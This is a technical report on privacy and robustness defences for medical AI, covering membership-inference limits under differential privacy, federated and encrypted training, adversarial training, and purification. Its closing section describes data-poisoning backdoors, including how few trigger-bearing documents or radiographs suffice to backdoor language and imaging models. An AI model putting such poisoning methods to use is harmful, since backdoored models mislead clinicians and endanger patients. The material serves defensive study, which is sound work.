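Someone who tests whether a record was in the training data has to turn what they see into a yes or a no. Let S be the set of finished models for which this attacker would answer yes. If the record was absent, the probability that training produces a model in S is the attack's false-positive rate. If the record was present, that probability is the true-positive rate, the share of members that the attack catches. The definition of differential privacy then gives

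true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Because S could be any set, the limit covers every possible attack, including those that nobody has invented. The same reasoning applied to the attacker's "no" answers gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large:

true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − false-positive rate − δ).

The false-positive rate matters because an attacker who wrongly labels half the population as members of the training set has learned nothing useful. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) therefore describes an attacker who wants to identify as many members as possible while keeping the false-positive rate at a level such as 0.1%.

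| ε | Most members caught, 1% false positives | Most members caught, 0.01% false positives | Highest level a 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% | 97% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99.6% |

These figures leave out δ. The last column assumes an insurer who thinks there is a 1% chance that an applicant's record helped to train a model for a rare disease. A "yes" from the attack multiplies the odds by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which cannot exceed e^ε. The insurer's estimate can therefore rise to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, but the limit at ε = 8 is 97%, which gives the applicant almost no assurance.

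Applied together at every false-positive rate, the two limits also cap the attack's AUC at e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.73 for ε = 1 and 0.95 for ε = 3.

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* and concluded that models can stay clinically acceptable at privacy budgets of around 10 but often lose substantial accuracy at around 1. However, the proof rules out very little at budgets of around 10.

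Real attacks may reveal far less than the proven limit allows. Erlingsson and colleagues attacked a model of shopping records with a proven ε of 10 and identified only 7.8% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. Their attack was simple, so the result doesn't show how well a better attacker would do. An ε of 10 may still be worthwhile, but tests would have to show that.

### One image or one patient

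The "record" in the definition is often a single image, and many patients have several. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 591,884 chest radiographs from five datasets. They state that their guarantees cover each radiograph, not each patient. In two of those datasets, patients contributed an average of 3.6 images.

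Suppose a patient has four images in the data and the guarantee is ε = 1 per image. Removing one image can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to e, so removing all four can change it by a factor of up to e⁴. The patient's guarantee is therefore only ε = 4, and the largest share of members an attacker could identify at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 2.7% to 55%. The allowance δ also grows, to (1 + e + e² + e³)δ, or about 31δ. For an intensive-care patient with 30 daily radiographs, the same calculation gives ε = 30, which provides no meaningful protection. These are worst cases, and the true loss may be smaller, but the hospital can't promise the patient anything better without further analysis.

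Developers can fix this by making the patient the unit of protection. *PrivMedChat* (2026), a system for medical conversations, formally defines two datasets as neighbours if one contains all of a patient's examples and the other contains none. In DP-SGD, the software would pick patients at random instead of images, add up each chosen patient's gradients and clip that total to C, so a patient with 30 images would have no more influence than a patient with one. *PrivMedChat* itself protects single examples by default and leaves patient-level accounting as an extension.

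An alternative to clipping by person is to keep the image as the unit of privacy and shrink its budget. Guaranteeing ε = 1 for patients with up to four images would require ε = 0.25 for each image, and the extra noise would affect everyone's results. For language models, *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that clipping by person usually produces a more useful model than shrinking the budget this way.

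Either approach requires knowing which images belong to which patient. One of the datasets that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used has no patient identifiers. The ten hospitals would also have to recognise a patient who had attended two of them, or the training would treat that patient as two people and use the privacy budget twice.

If the hospitals start with a network that someone else trained on patients' radiographs, a guarantee for their own training doesn't cover those earlier patients. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore also tested a starting network trained with DP-SGD on MIMIC-CXR, a research collection of hospital radiographs. Training the starting network this way extends protection to the images in that collection.

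### Retraining spends the budget

Suppose the ten hospitals jointly release a model each year with ε = 2, trained on all the radiographs collected so far. An attacker can study five years of releases together. For a patient whose radiograph was in every training run, the five factors of e² multiply to e¹⁰, so the combined ε is 10. A single release limits the attacker to identifying 7.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, but the five together impose practically no limit.

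Gaussian differential privacy, the form of accounting that Ziller and colleagues used, gives a tighter bound on the combined privacy loss. It treats the noise in each release roughly as a single draw from a bell curve, so the combined loss grows closer to the square root of the number of releases. With δ at 1/100,000 throughout, five releases at ε = 2 have a combined ε of about 5 instead of 10, but ε = 5 still allows an attacker to identify nearly all members at a 1% false-positive rate.

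Hospitals could set a limit on total privacy loss in advance and divide it among releases. With a limit of 2 and one release a year for five years, simple addition allows 0.4 per release, so every release would need more noise. Hospitals could instead continue from last year's model and train only on new patients. Each patient's data would then enter only one training run, with a privacy loss of 2. Patients who came back in a later year would be an exception, because their data would be used again.

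Networks updated only on new patients' data tend to forget what they learned from earlier patients. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) notes that federated methods designed to prevent this forgetting rarely offer a formal privacy guarantee beyond keeping the records local.

Deleting a record doesn't restore the privacy budget, because old copies of the model are still in circulation. Stopping training early doesn't restore it either if the developers decide afterwards which version was best. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues kept the version that scored highest during each run, and they point out that its privacy guarantee is still that of the whole run.

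### Private votes

Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) adds noise to votes instead of gradients. As in partition aggregation, the developers train separate models, called teachers, on separate groups of patients, so one patient can change at most one vote. The teachers vote on labels for images that carry no privacy risk, such as unlabeled public radiographs, and the software adds random noise to the vote counts before it selects the winning label. The developers then train a new model, the student, on those images and their noisy labels, and release only the student.

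If 100 teachers vote 90 to 10, noise of a few votes will almost never change the label, but at 51 to 49 it makes either label almost equally likely. Each label uses some of the privacy budget, so developers request only as many as the student needs. Later queries to the student use none of it.

PATE works with any kind of model, but it needs suitable public images and enough patients for every teacher. Hospitals could act as the teachers. *Privacy-Preserving and Trustworthy Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* (2024) describes a related design in which participants train their own models, add noise to the labels and vote under encryption. But with only ten hospitals, noise large enough to hide one vote would often change the result.

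### What keeping data local and encrypted protects

Federated learning, secure aggregation and encrypted computation protect data during training or prediction, but none of them limits what the finished model reveals.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Patients' records | The coordinator and the other hospitals | Each hospital's updates; the finished model |
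| Secure aggregation | Each hospital's update | The coordinator | The sum of the updates; the finished model |
| Encrypted computation | Data, and sometimes the model, during computing | Whoever runs the computers | Results after decryption |
| DP-SGD | The influence of one record | Anyone who sees the finished model | Records, to whoever runs the training |

In federated learning, a hospital's model updates can reveal the patient records used to compute them. Ziller and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed detailed medical images from federated training, including images where a missing breast suggested a history of cancer. They also note that an attacker who joins the training may be able to capture other participants' updates.

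Secure aggregation hides each update by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. Suppose three hospitals want to add up the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The first and second hospitals secretly agree on the number 5, the first and third on 2, and the second and third on 9. In each pair, one hospital adds the number to its value and the other subtracts it. The coordinator receives 7.2, 4.5 and −10.9, which look meaningless individually but add up to the correct total of 0.8. Real systems use far larger random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the original. If all the hospitals but one conspire, they can find the remaining hospital's value by subtracting their own from the total. With only two hospitals, each can always work out the other's update this way.

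Encrypted computation lets a computer work on data that it can't read. A hospital could send an encrypted radiograph to an outside company and get back an encrypted diagnosis that only the hospital can open. The company learns nothing about the image, but the hospital gets the same answer it would get without encryption, and it can use a series of such answers for membership inference. Ziller and colleagues cite earlier findings that encrypted models can leak sensitive information.

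If ten hospitals train a model together in perfect secrecy, they get the same model they would have got by training it openly, so any attack that needs only the finished model works just as well. To limit what these attacks reveal about patients, the hospitals have to change the model itself.

DP-SGD and secure aggregation are still useful together. A coordinator can add the noise for DP-SGD only if the hospitals trust it with their unprotected updates. If they don't, each of the ten hospitals could add the full noise itself, but the noise in the total would then be √10 (about 3.2) times larger than necessary. With secure aggregation, each hospital can instead add noise of standard deviation σC/√10. The noise in the total then has standard deviation σC, and the coordinator never sees an individual update, so it can't use robust aggregation.

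### Rare diseases and memorisation

Some of the accuracy that models lose under differential privacy may be unavoidable. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, for some kinds of data, the most accurate possible model has to memorise individual records.

One way to measure memorisation is to train a model many times with and without a given record. If the model gets that record right in 90% of the runs that included it and 20% of the runs that left it out, the record's memorisation score is 0.7. A high score means the model couldn't have predicted the answer from the other patients' records.

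Suppose that the 100,000 radiographs include exactly one patient with an unusual pattern of scarring. If the pattern occurs in about one patient in 100,000, it will probably appear again, and memorising the diagnosis will help the detector. If it occurs in one patient in ten million, memorising the diagnosis will almost certainly be useless. A single example can't show which is true, and an algorithm that ignores all such cases misses the useful ones, so the best strategy is to memorise them all.

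How much accuracy a model loses by not fitting unique records depends on how many there are. In Feldman's example, 50,000 records are drawn from 50,000 possible subgroups, a few of them common and most of them rare. About 17% of the records are the only one from their subgroup. The best possible model errs on about 15% of new cases, and a model that fails to fit the unique records has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

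Differential privacy limits this kind of learning. If ten diagnoses are equally plausible for a unique patient, a model with no information about the case is right 10% of the time. At ε = 1, training on that patient's record can raise this to at most about 27%, because the bound again multiplies the probability by e. The limit weakens as ε increases, and above ε = 2.3 this formula no longer sets any limit. A hospital that chooses ε = 10 avoids the proven loss of accuracy but gives up most of the proven protection.

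Limiting a model's ability to memorise increases error more for smaller groups. In another of Feldman's examples, two groups have equally varied cases, but one contributes 50,000 records and the other 10,000. Halving the model's ability to memorise adds 1.5 percentage points of error in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one.

The argument depends on other records giving little help with a unique case. But many rare diseases share signs with common ones, and a model can learn those signs from other patients. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites experiments on images and text that support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. Memorising is also risky because, as *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) notes, a mislabelled record looks statistically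 the same as a useful rare one during training. A model that memorises rare diagnoses will therefore memorise some wrong ones too.

More patients would ease the conflict. If 200 people in a training batch have the same rare disease, their clipped gradients can add up to 200C, enough to stand out from the noise even though no single patient's gradient does. This is a good reason for hospitals to train together on rare diseases, although federated learning does not guarantee privacy by itself. Feldman also suggests using a weaker privacy setting for some subgroups if the gain in accuracy justifies the risk. For a rare disease, that would weaken protection for the patients whose presence in the data reveals the most.

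## Laboratory tests of defences against altered medical inputs

In laboratory tests, researchers typically let the attacker change every pixel by up to 4 or 8 grey levels out of 255 (written as 4/255 or 8/255). On a 224 × 224 greyscale image, a change of 4 levels to every pixel has a length of about 3.5, eleven times the radius of 0.32 that smoothing certified for the example radiograph. Against attacks this strong, developers mostly rely on defences supported by test results but not by proof.

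### Training on altered images

Adversarial training searches for the worst small change to each training image and adjusts the model to withstand it. Most developers approximate this search with projected gradient descent (PGD). Suppose a pixel has a grey level of 100 and the limit is 4 levels. The software works out whether brightening or darkening the pixel would increase the model's error, and moves it one level in that direction. It does this for all the pixels at once and repeats it perhaps ten times, keeping this pixel between 96 and 104 throughout. It then trains the model on the altered image with the correct label. PGD finds a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one, so a model that resists it in training may still fail against a better search.

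TRADES, a widely used variant, lets the developer weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

L is the model's error on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the attacker adds the change δ. A larger β puts more weight on keeping those probabilities the same.

Suppose model A gives a pneumonia image a probability of 0.90 before the attack and 0.60 after it, while model B gives 0.80 and 0.75. L is 0.105 for A and 0.223 for B, and KL is 0.226 for A and 0.007 for B. With β = 5, the total loss, L + β × KL, is 1.24 for A and 0.26 for B, so training favours B, the steadier model. With β = 0.1, the total is 0.13 for A and 0.22 for B, so training favours A.

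### Accuracy on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, used TRADES, a robust training method, with β = 5 to train models on five tasks from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. They then attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a perturbation size of 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, which prevents a model from scoring well by always choosing the most common diagnosis. The table gives the two tasks on which robust training reduced balanced accuracy most.

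| Test images | Tissue slides, ordinary training | Tissue slides, adversarial training | Retinal scans, ordinary training | Retinal scans, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 60.9% |
| Under AutoAttack | 0% | 57.5% | 0% | 59.0% |

Across all five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by 2 to 12 percentage points. Under attack, the ordinary models' accuracy fell to nearly 0%, while the adversarially trained models kept between 57% and 74%. The highest figure was for pneumonia on chest radiographs, where the attack reduced the adversarially trained model's balanced accuracy only from 83.7% to 73.9%.

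On the tissue slides, adversarial training would reduce the total number of errors only once attackers had altered about 18% of the slides. Hardly any hospital faces attacks on that scale. But attackers choose images for which a wrong answer is worth money, so counting all errors equally understates the benefit of the training.

Adversarial training helped with degraded images, which are a more common problem than attacks, on four of the five tasks. Mouton and colleagues degraded the images with software, adding noise and blur, changing the contrast and compressing the files. They caution that images from another hospital might give different results, and that ordinary models might have done better if they had also been trained on degraded images.

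Mouton and colleagues also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy. They took training images that an ordinary model classified correctly, altered each one by at most 4/255 until the model assigned it to a different, randomly selected class, and relabelled it with that class. To a radiologist, the new dataset would look like ordinary images with wrong labels. They then trained a second model on this dataset and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. It reached 59.2% accuracy on the tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on pneumonia, compared with 50%. The second model could only have learned from patterns too faint to see, so those patterns carry real diagnostic information. An attacker can easily reverse them, and adversarial training makes the model rely on them less.

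All the images in the study were 32 × 32 pixels. A chest radiograph is about 35 cm wide, so at this resolution each pixel would represent about 11 mm, and a 6 mm lung nodule would be smaller than one pixel. The results therefore can't show how adversarial training affects detection of small nodules.

Dong and colleagues tested stronger attacks, at 8/255, on several types of network. For grading diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs, they compared a large network, Wide-ResNet, with a light one, MobileNetV2. After adversarial training, the large network was 57.9% accurate on clean photographs and 41.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.9% and 24.2% for the light one. With ordinary training, their clean accuracies were 63.7% and 48.5%. A hospital that now uses a light network could therefore gain both clean and robust accuracy by switching to a large, adversarially trained one. However,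 the test set had only 240 photographs, so each figure could be off by about six points by chance, and differences of two or three points between training methods mean little.

Some of the robust scores are no better than a model would get by always giving the same answer. On a two-class version of the retinal task, one of the methods that Dong and colleagues rate as more robust scored 55.0% on clean photographs and 49.2% under AutoAttack. A model that always gave the more common answer would score at least 50%, with or without an attack.

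Adversarial training also left a chest radiograph model vulnerable to stronger attacks. Dong and colleagues trained the model on 8,000 radiographs to recognise 14 diseases. Adversarial training at 4/255 raised its diagnostic AUC on clean images from 0.710 to 0.736, so robust training doesn't always reduce clean performance. The researchers suggest that the slightly altered copies served as useful extra training data. Under a PGD attack, the AUC was 0.659 at 1/255 but fell to 0.517, close to chance, at 4/255.

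They also adversarially trained a model that links radiographs to text, using one collection of radiographs, and tested it on three others. They conclude that the robustness carried over effectively, but on PadChest, which covers 192 diseases, the best method had an AUC of 0.505 under attack, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Models that outline structures seem easier to protect than models that diagnose disease. The Dice score measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one, from 0 to 1. For lungs on chest radiographs, adversarial training lowered the score on unaltered images only from 0.988 to 0.981 and raised the score under a PGD attack at 8/255 from 0.246 to 0.860.

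### Comparing with the best ordinary model

When a paper reports 84% clean accuracy for a robust model, readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost in making it robust unless the paper also reports an ordinary model's score. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated this loss for 186 adversarially trained models of everyday photographs from RobustBench, a public ranking. He compared each model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, and with the best ordinary model published by the same year.

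| Photographs | Attack limit | Average clean accuracy of robust models | Points below the same design | Points below the year's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per pixel | 87.5% | 7.6 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Total length 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per pixel | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.4 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per pixel | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.8 |

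The accuracy loss is larger against the year's best model because robustness researchers often use network designs that no longer lead in ordinary classification. Comparing models of the same design leaves out the accuracy a buyer loses by accepting an older one. But some of the leading ordinary models were trained on huge extra collections of photographs, so adversarial training doesn't account for the whole difference. About half of Bunzel's same-design comparisons are also approximate, because nobody had published a result for the exact network with ordinary training.

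Mouton and colleagues used the same network for their ordinary and robust models, so their loss of 2 to 12 points measures the effect of making a given network robust. A developer who has already chosen a network needs that figure. A hospital choosing between products needs to compare the robust model with the best classifier on the market, and would probably find a larger loss.

Robust models have become closer in accuracy to ordinary models. On ImageNet, the average robust model published in 2019 was 25 percentage points less accurate than that year's best ordinary model, and by 2024 the gap was just under 14 points. The most robust model classified 78.8% of clean photographs correctly and 62.1% under attack, while the best ordinary model classified 91.0% of clean photographs correctly. The ranking includes no robust models from after 2024, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap further.

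### Degraded images and borderline cases

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tried to protect against both attacks and changes in image quality with one method, RTDA. It trains the model on three versions of each image: the original, an attacked copy and a copy with changes such as higher contrast. Training minimises the error on the attacked copy plus a penalty for disagreement between the predictions for the three versions.

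Tests on chest radiographs, mammograms and lung ultrasound compared RTDA with plain adversarial training and other methods. On the radiographs, robust training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Plain adversarial training beat RTDA by 3 to 5 points under strong attacks, but only RTDA both resisted attacks and gave reliable probabilities on normal and high-contrast images. On ultrasound, RTDA lost some accuracy on unaltered images but stayed above 70% under the strongest attack, while a closely related method fell to around 30%.

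The mammogram results are harder to interpret. Even the ordinary model stayed above 50% under fairly strong attacks, although 50% on a two-way task may be no better than guessing. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suspect that attacks are harder to construct on these larger images (1024 × 1024 pixels). Alternatively, their only test attack, PGD with 20 steps, may have missed harmful changes that a better attack would find.

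RTDA also had an advantage in the contrast tests because its training included similar contrast changes, but a new scanner could alter images in ways nobody anticipated. The ultrasound dataset consisted of 3,119 frames from 195 videos, and the paper does not state whether frames from the same video were kept together when the data was split into training and test sets. If they weren't, the accuracy figures are too high, for the same reason that splitting the ten hospitals' radiographs by image would inflate their scores.

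Researchers disagree about how to treat images that a model only narrowly classifies correctly. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly they altered such images during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. This hardly changed the trained model's robustness, but milder alterations improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Weakening the alterations to the other images greatly reduced robustness. If this holds in medicine, developers could recover some accuracy on unaltered inputs by using weaker alterations on borderline cases during training.

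### Heart traces, patient records and tissue slides

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach with electrocardiograms (ECGs) from children with congenital heart disease. It adds altered versions of borderline ECGs to the training data. That may suit a small dataset with few borderline cases, but the CIFAR-10 result suggests that robustness depends more on the clear cases.

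Training a model to resist one kind of ECG alteration does not guarantee that it will resist another. *SCAR* (2025) compares small added noise with changes to the heartbeat's shape that plausibly imitate disease. An ordinary model scored only 4.1% under a PGD attack. Training on PGD noise gave 90.2% robustness to the imitations, but training on the imitations gave only 3.0% robustness to noise. Combining the two kinds of training kept the 90.2% and gave 71.2% accuracy on unaltered recordings. A model can't normally classify more recordings correctly under attack than without one, so the 90.2% must be calculated differently, perhaps as the share of attacks that failed to produce the intended diagnosis.

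Bedside heart monitors need an answer within moments, so it is impractical to use smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of each recording. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) instead train a model to separate the waves that make up a heartbeat from irrelevant artefacts in the recording. They report that the model matches the certified robustness of smoothing while processing each recording only once.

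Researchers have tested defences less systematically on tables of laboratory values and diagnosis codes. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2025 literature review that isn't specific to health care, found that adversarial training was the most common defence, with 18 studies, but that the field lacked standard benchmarks. The only defence in the review that was designed specifically for tables adds constraints between columns. For example, a patient's body mass index has to match their height and weight, so an attacker who changes one of the three values must also change another. This makes it harder to keep the change small and unnoticed.

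For pathology, *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025) presents a training method that uses the grouping of small image patches into slides and slides into patients. The method alters patches and teaches the model to recognise which ones come from the same slide or patient. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, it improved robustness by 43.9% for patches, 60.7% for slides and 58.3% for patients, compared with similar training without altered images. Most of that gain came from adversarial training itself, because the method improved robustness by only 7% to 11% over a version that treated each patch separately. The study used 229,000 training patches of 300 × 300 pixels, which preserve much more detail than the 32 × 32 images in MedMNIST.

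### Computing cost

Mouton and colleagues found that training with ten PGD steps takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, because each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network. If ordinary training of the ten hospitals' pneumonia detector took two days, adversarial training would take nearly three weeks. Dong and colleagues measured smaller increases for classification. One pass through the retinal training photographs took 16 seconds with ordinary training and 54 to 62 seconds with adversarial training. For outlining skin lesions, the time rose from 14 to 149 seconds.

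Developers also have to train many versions of a robust model to find good settings. Mouton and colleagues tried between 12 and 32 combinations of settings for each robust model, and they shortened the search on some datasets because of the computation required. The hospitals would have to repeat much of this work at every annual retraining. Once trained, though, a robust model processes an image as quickly as an ordinary model of the same design.

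### Compression and filtering

A hospital that buys a finished classifier may be unable to retrain it, but it can still process images before they reach the model. One simple filter reduces the number of grey levels, for example by rounding every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. Lung tissue with a grey level of 130 then becomes 128, and so does any altered version between 126 and 134, so the filter removes the attacker's change. But it also removes a faint nodule with a level of 135, which becomes 128 too. If the tissue itself has a level of 135, an attacker who raises it by 4 pushes it across a rounding boundary, and the filtered value becomes 144 instead of 128, a difference of 16.

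JPEG compression, used as a defence, divides an image into blocks, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine patterns heavily. In a version that Dong and colleagues describe for outlining structures in retinal and skin images, the designers adjusted the rounding to limit the loss of accuracy. Another defence, MedRDF, makes several noisy copies of an image, cleans each with a denoising network, and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. It resembles randomized smoothing and also gives the doctor a confidence score.

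Most filters of this kind later failed against attackers who knew how they worked, according to Wang and colleagues, so they are a weaker choice than they first seemed. *HQMSGAN*, a paper on a more elaborate image-cleaning network, warns that they can also remove vital details. Some developers have therefore trained denoisers to preserve the features that the classifier uses for diagnosis instead of the exact pixels. This protects small nodules only if the classifier already detects them. A hospital can check any filter by running the model on the same unaltered images with and without it and counting the nodules of each size that the model misses.

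### Purification with a generative model

Purification replaces the fixed filter with a generative model, which has learned what normal images look like. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It first mixes the image with random noise,

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise,

and then the generative model removes the noise step by step. A smaller a means more noise. With a = 0.9 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, ten times the largest change that an attacker can make to a pixel at 8/255. The attacker's pattern gets lost in the noise, and the generative model has no reason to recreate it.

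In 2022, DiffPure outperformed adversarial training on three collections of everyday photographs and faces, often by a large margin. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applied the approach to images of metastatic tissue. Later work has focused on how purification damages the image. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that DiffPure and several of its successors disrupt image content too much. According to *NADD* (2026), adding more noise removes stronger attacks but also makes the cleaned image more likely to belong to a different class from the original.

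Purifying a radiograph could replace a nodule with convincing healthy lung. The risk is probably greatest for small or rare findings, because the noise added during purification easily hides them and the generative model has seen few examples. Blurring is visible, but a radiologist who saw only the purified image would have no sign that anything was missing. The hospital should therefore keep the original and show it to the radiologist. Running the generative model also adds processing time for every image.

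*Secure yet fragile* studies a defence for medical models that link images to text. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings of altered images tend to change unusually little when a small amount of random noise is added to the image. The defence tests for this stability and, if it finds it, searches for a small counter-change that moves the embedding away from where the attacker put it, rather than redrawing the image. Images without this stability go through unaltered, so they keep their fine detail.

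### Detectors of altered images

A detector leaves each image unchanged and only checks whether it has been altered. Some detectors are classifiers trained on both clean and altered images, while others are trained only on clean ones. Dong and colleagues describe one that records the features a diagnostic network computes just before its answer, estimates how common each combination of features is among clean images, and rejects images with very unlikely combinations. Another detector measures how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, and its developers applied it to electronic health records as well as images.

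Even a perfect detector would not diagnose the images it rejected, so a radiologist would have to read them without the model. The detector does not change the images, so it preserves small nodules, but an attacker could still delay care by making it reject many images.

*LatAtk*, a paper on attacks against medical images, cites early work by Ma and colleagues, who found that models were easier to fool with altered medical images than with altered everyday photographs, but that the altered medical images were also easy to detect. They attributed the easy detection to the attacks' extensive changes outside the lesion, where changes should have little effect on the diagnosis. That clue depends on the attacks used at the time, which researchers had developed for everyday photographs. The attack in *LatAtk* concentrates its changes on the lesion, so a detector that looks for changes elsewhere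 would have less to find.

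## Laboratory tests of defences against poisoned medical training data

In the earlier example, partition aggregation guaranteed that a prediction would not change if an attacker added or removed up to about 30 images in a set of 100,000. The value of that guarantee depends on how many poisoned samples an attacker needs. Hospitals can make an attack harder by pooling more records if the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, such as 1%, but if a fixed number is enough, pooling only makes the poisoned records harder to find.

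### How many poisoned samples are enough

The best evidence comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, so a successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

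Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, or trained it further on a smaller dataset. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack succeeded. But they tested only a few simple backdoors and did not check whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant.

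Some health researchers treat the finding as a general rule. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, write that 100 to 500 samples can compromise health care models regardless of dataset size, and describe a hypothetical radiology model corrupted by 250 images out of a million. The paper draws on 41 earlier studies and reports no new experiments.

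The rule should hold for backdoors in images because clean radiographs don't contain the trigger, so a million more of them give the model no evidence against the association the attacker planted. It should fail when the attacker wants to make a model worse for everyone, because every clean record then counteracts the poisoned ones. Suppose a model predicts the average dose of a drug, 98 patients need 30 mg, and an attacker adds two false records of 100 mg. The average rises to 31.4 mg. With 9,998 genuine patients, the same two records raise it only to 30.01 mg, and the attacker would need about 200 false records to raise it by 1.4 mg.

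Experiments on images are consistent with the idea that a fixed number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor whatever the size of the training set, but they don't settle it. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) planted a backdoor in a pneumonia classifier with about 47 poisoned chest radiographs out of 4,708, and it worked on 98.9% of triggered test images. On the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images out of 50,000 gave a success rate of 91.7%. Both attacks poisoned 1% of the data, and the tasks differ, so the comparison can't separate the effect of number from that of proportion. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that an attack's success can depend strongly on dataset size even when the poisoned percentage stays the same. Percentages are therefore a poor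 measure of the threat, but this doesn't show that a fixed number is always enough. A direct test would add the same 250 poisoned radiographs to training sets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million.

Published tests on tables of patient data mostly vary the proportion of poisoned records. *SoK*, a 2024 study of security and privacy risks in health care AI, flipped randomly chosen labels in intensive-care records and trained six kinds of model to predict disease. With 10% of the labels wrong, a decision tree lost nearly 10% of its accuracy, while the accuracy of the other five models hardly changed. One of those five, a support vector machine, scored 88.5% with 10% of labels wrong and 11.5% with half of them wrong. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model gave every patient the same answer in the first case and the opposite answer in the second. A few wrong labels would hardly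 affect the accuracy of such a model, so its result at 10% may not show that it resists poisoning.

Carefully chosen records can do more damage than random errors. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) added 2% poisoned records to an international dataset for predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, which raised the typical model's dosing error by 29%. The average research centre had contributed about 2% of that dataset, so one dishonest centre could have supplied enough false records.

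Hospitals would be wise to assume that a large dataset offers no protection against backdoors, although it does dilute cruder attacks.

### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where each file came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If the ten hospitals learn that an annotator took bribes, they can remove that person's labels and retrain the pneumonia detector without discarding everyone else's work.

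Provenance matters even more for models that start from images collected on the web. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired web domains that the collection still linked to. In a collection of 400 million images, that is 40,000. If the compilers had stored a hash of each image, anyone downloading the collection later could detect replaced images.

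A record with genuine provenance can still be wrong. Abtahi and colleagues regard insiders as the most feasible attackers because insiders contribute data as part of their jobs. The provenance record for an insider's false label would look normal. Abtahi and colleagues also point out that privacy law can restrict the comparisons across patients and institutions that might reveal a pattern of false records.

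### Verified reference sets

Developers can also check a small set of records and compare the rest with it. The checking has to be slow and careful. Han and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with correct labels and only slightly changed pixels. The reference set can also contain poison. In the same work, one detector that relied on 100 supposedly clean images did worse than chance once the set included a single poisoned image.

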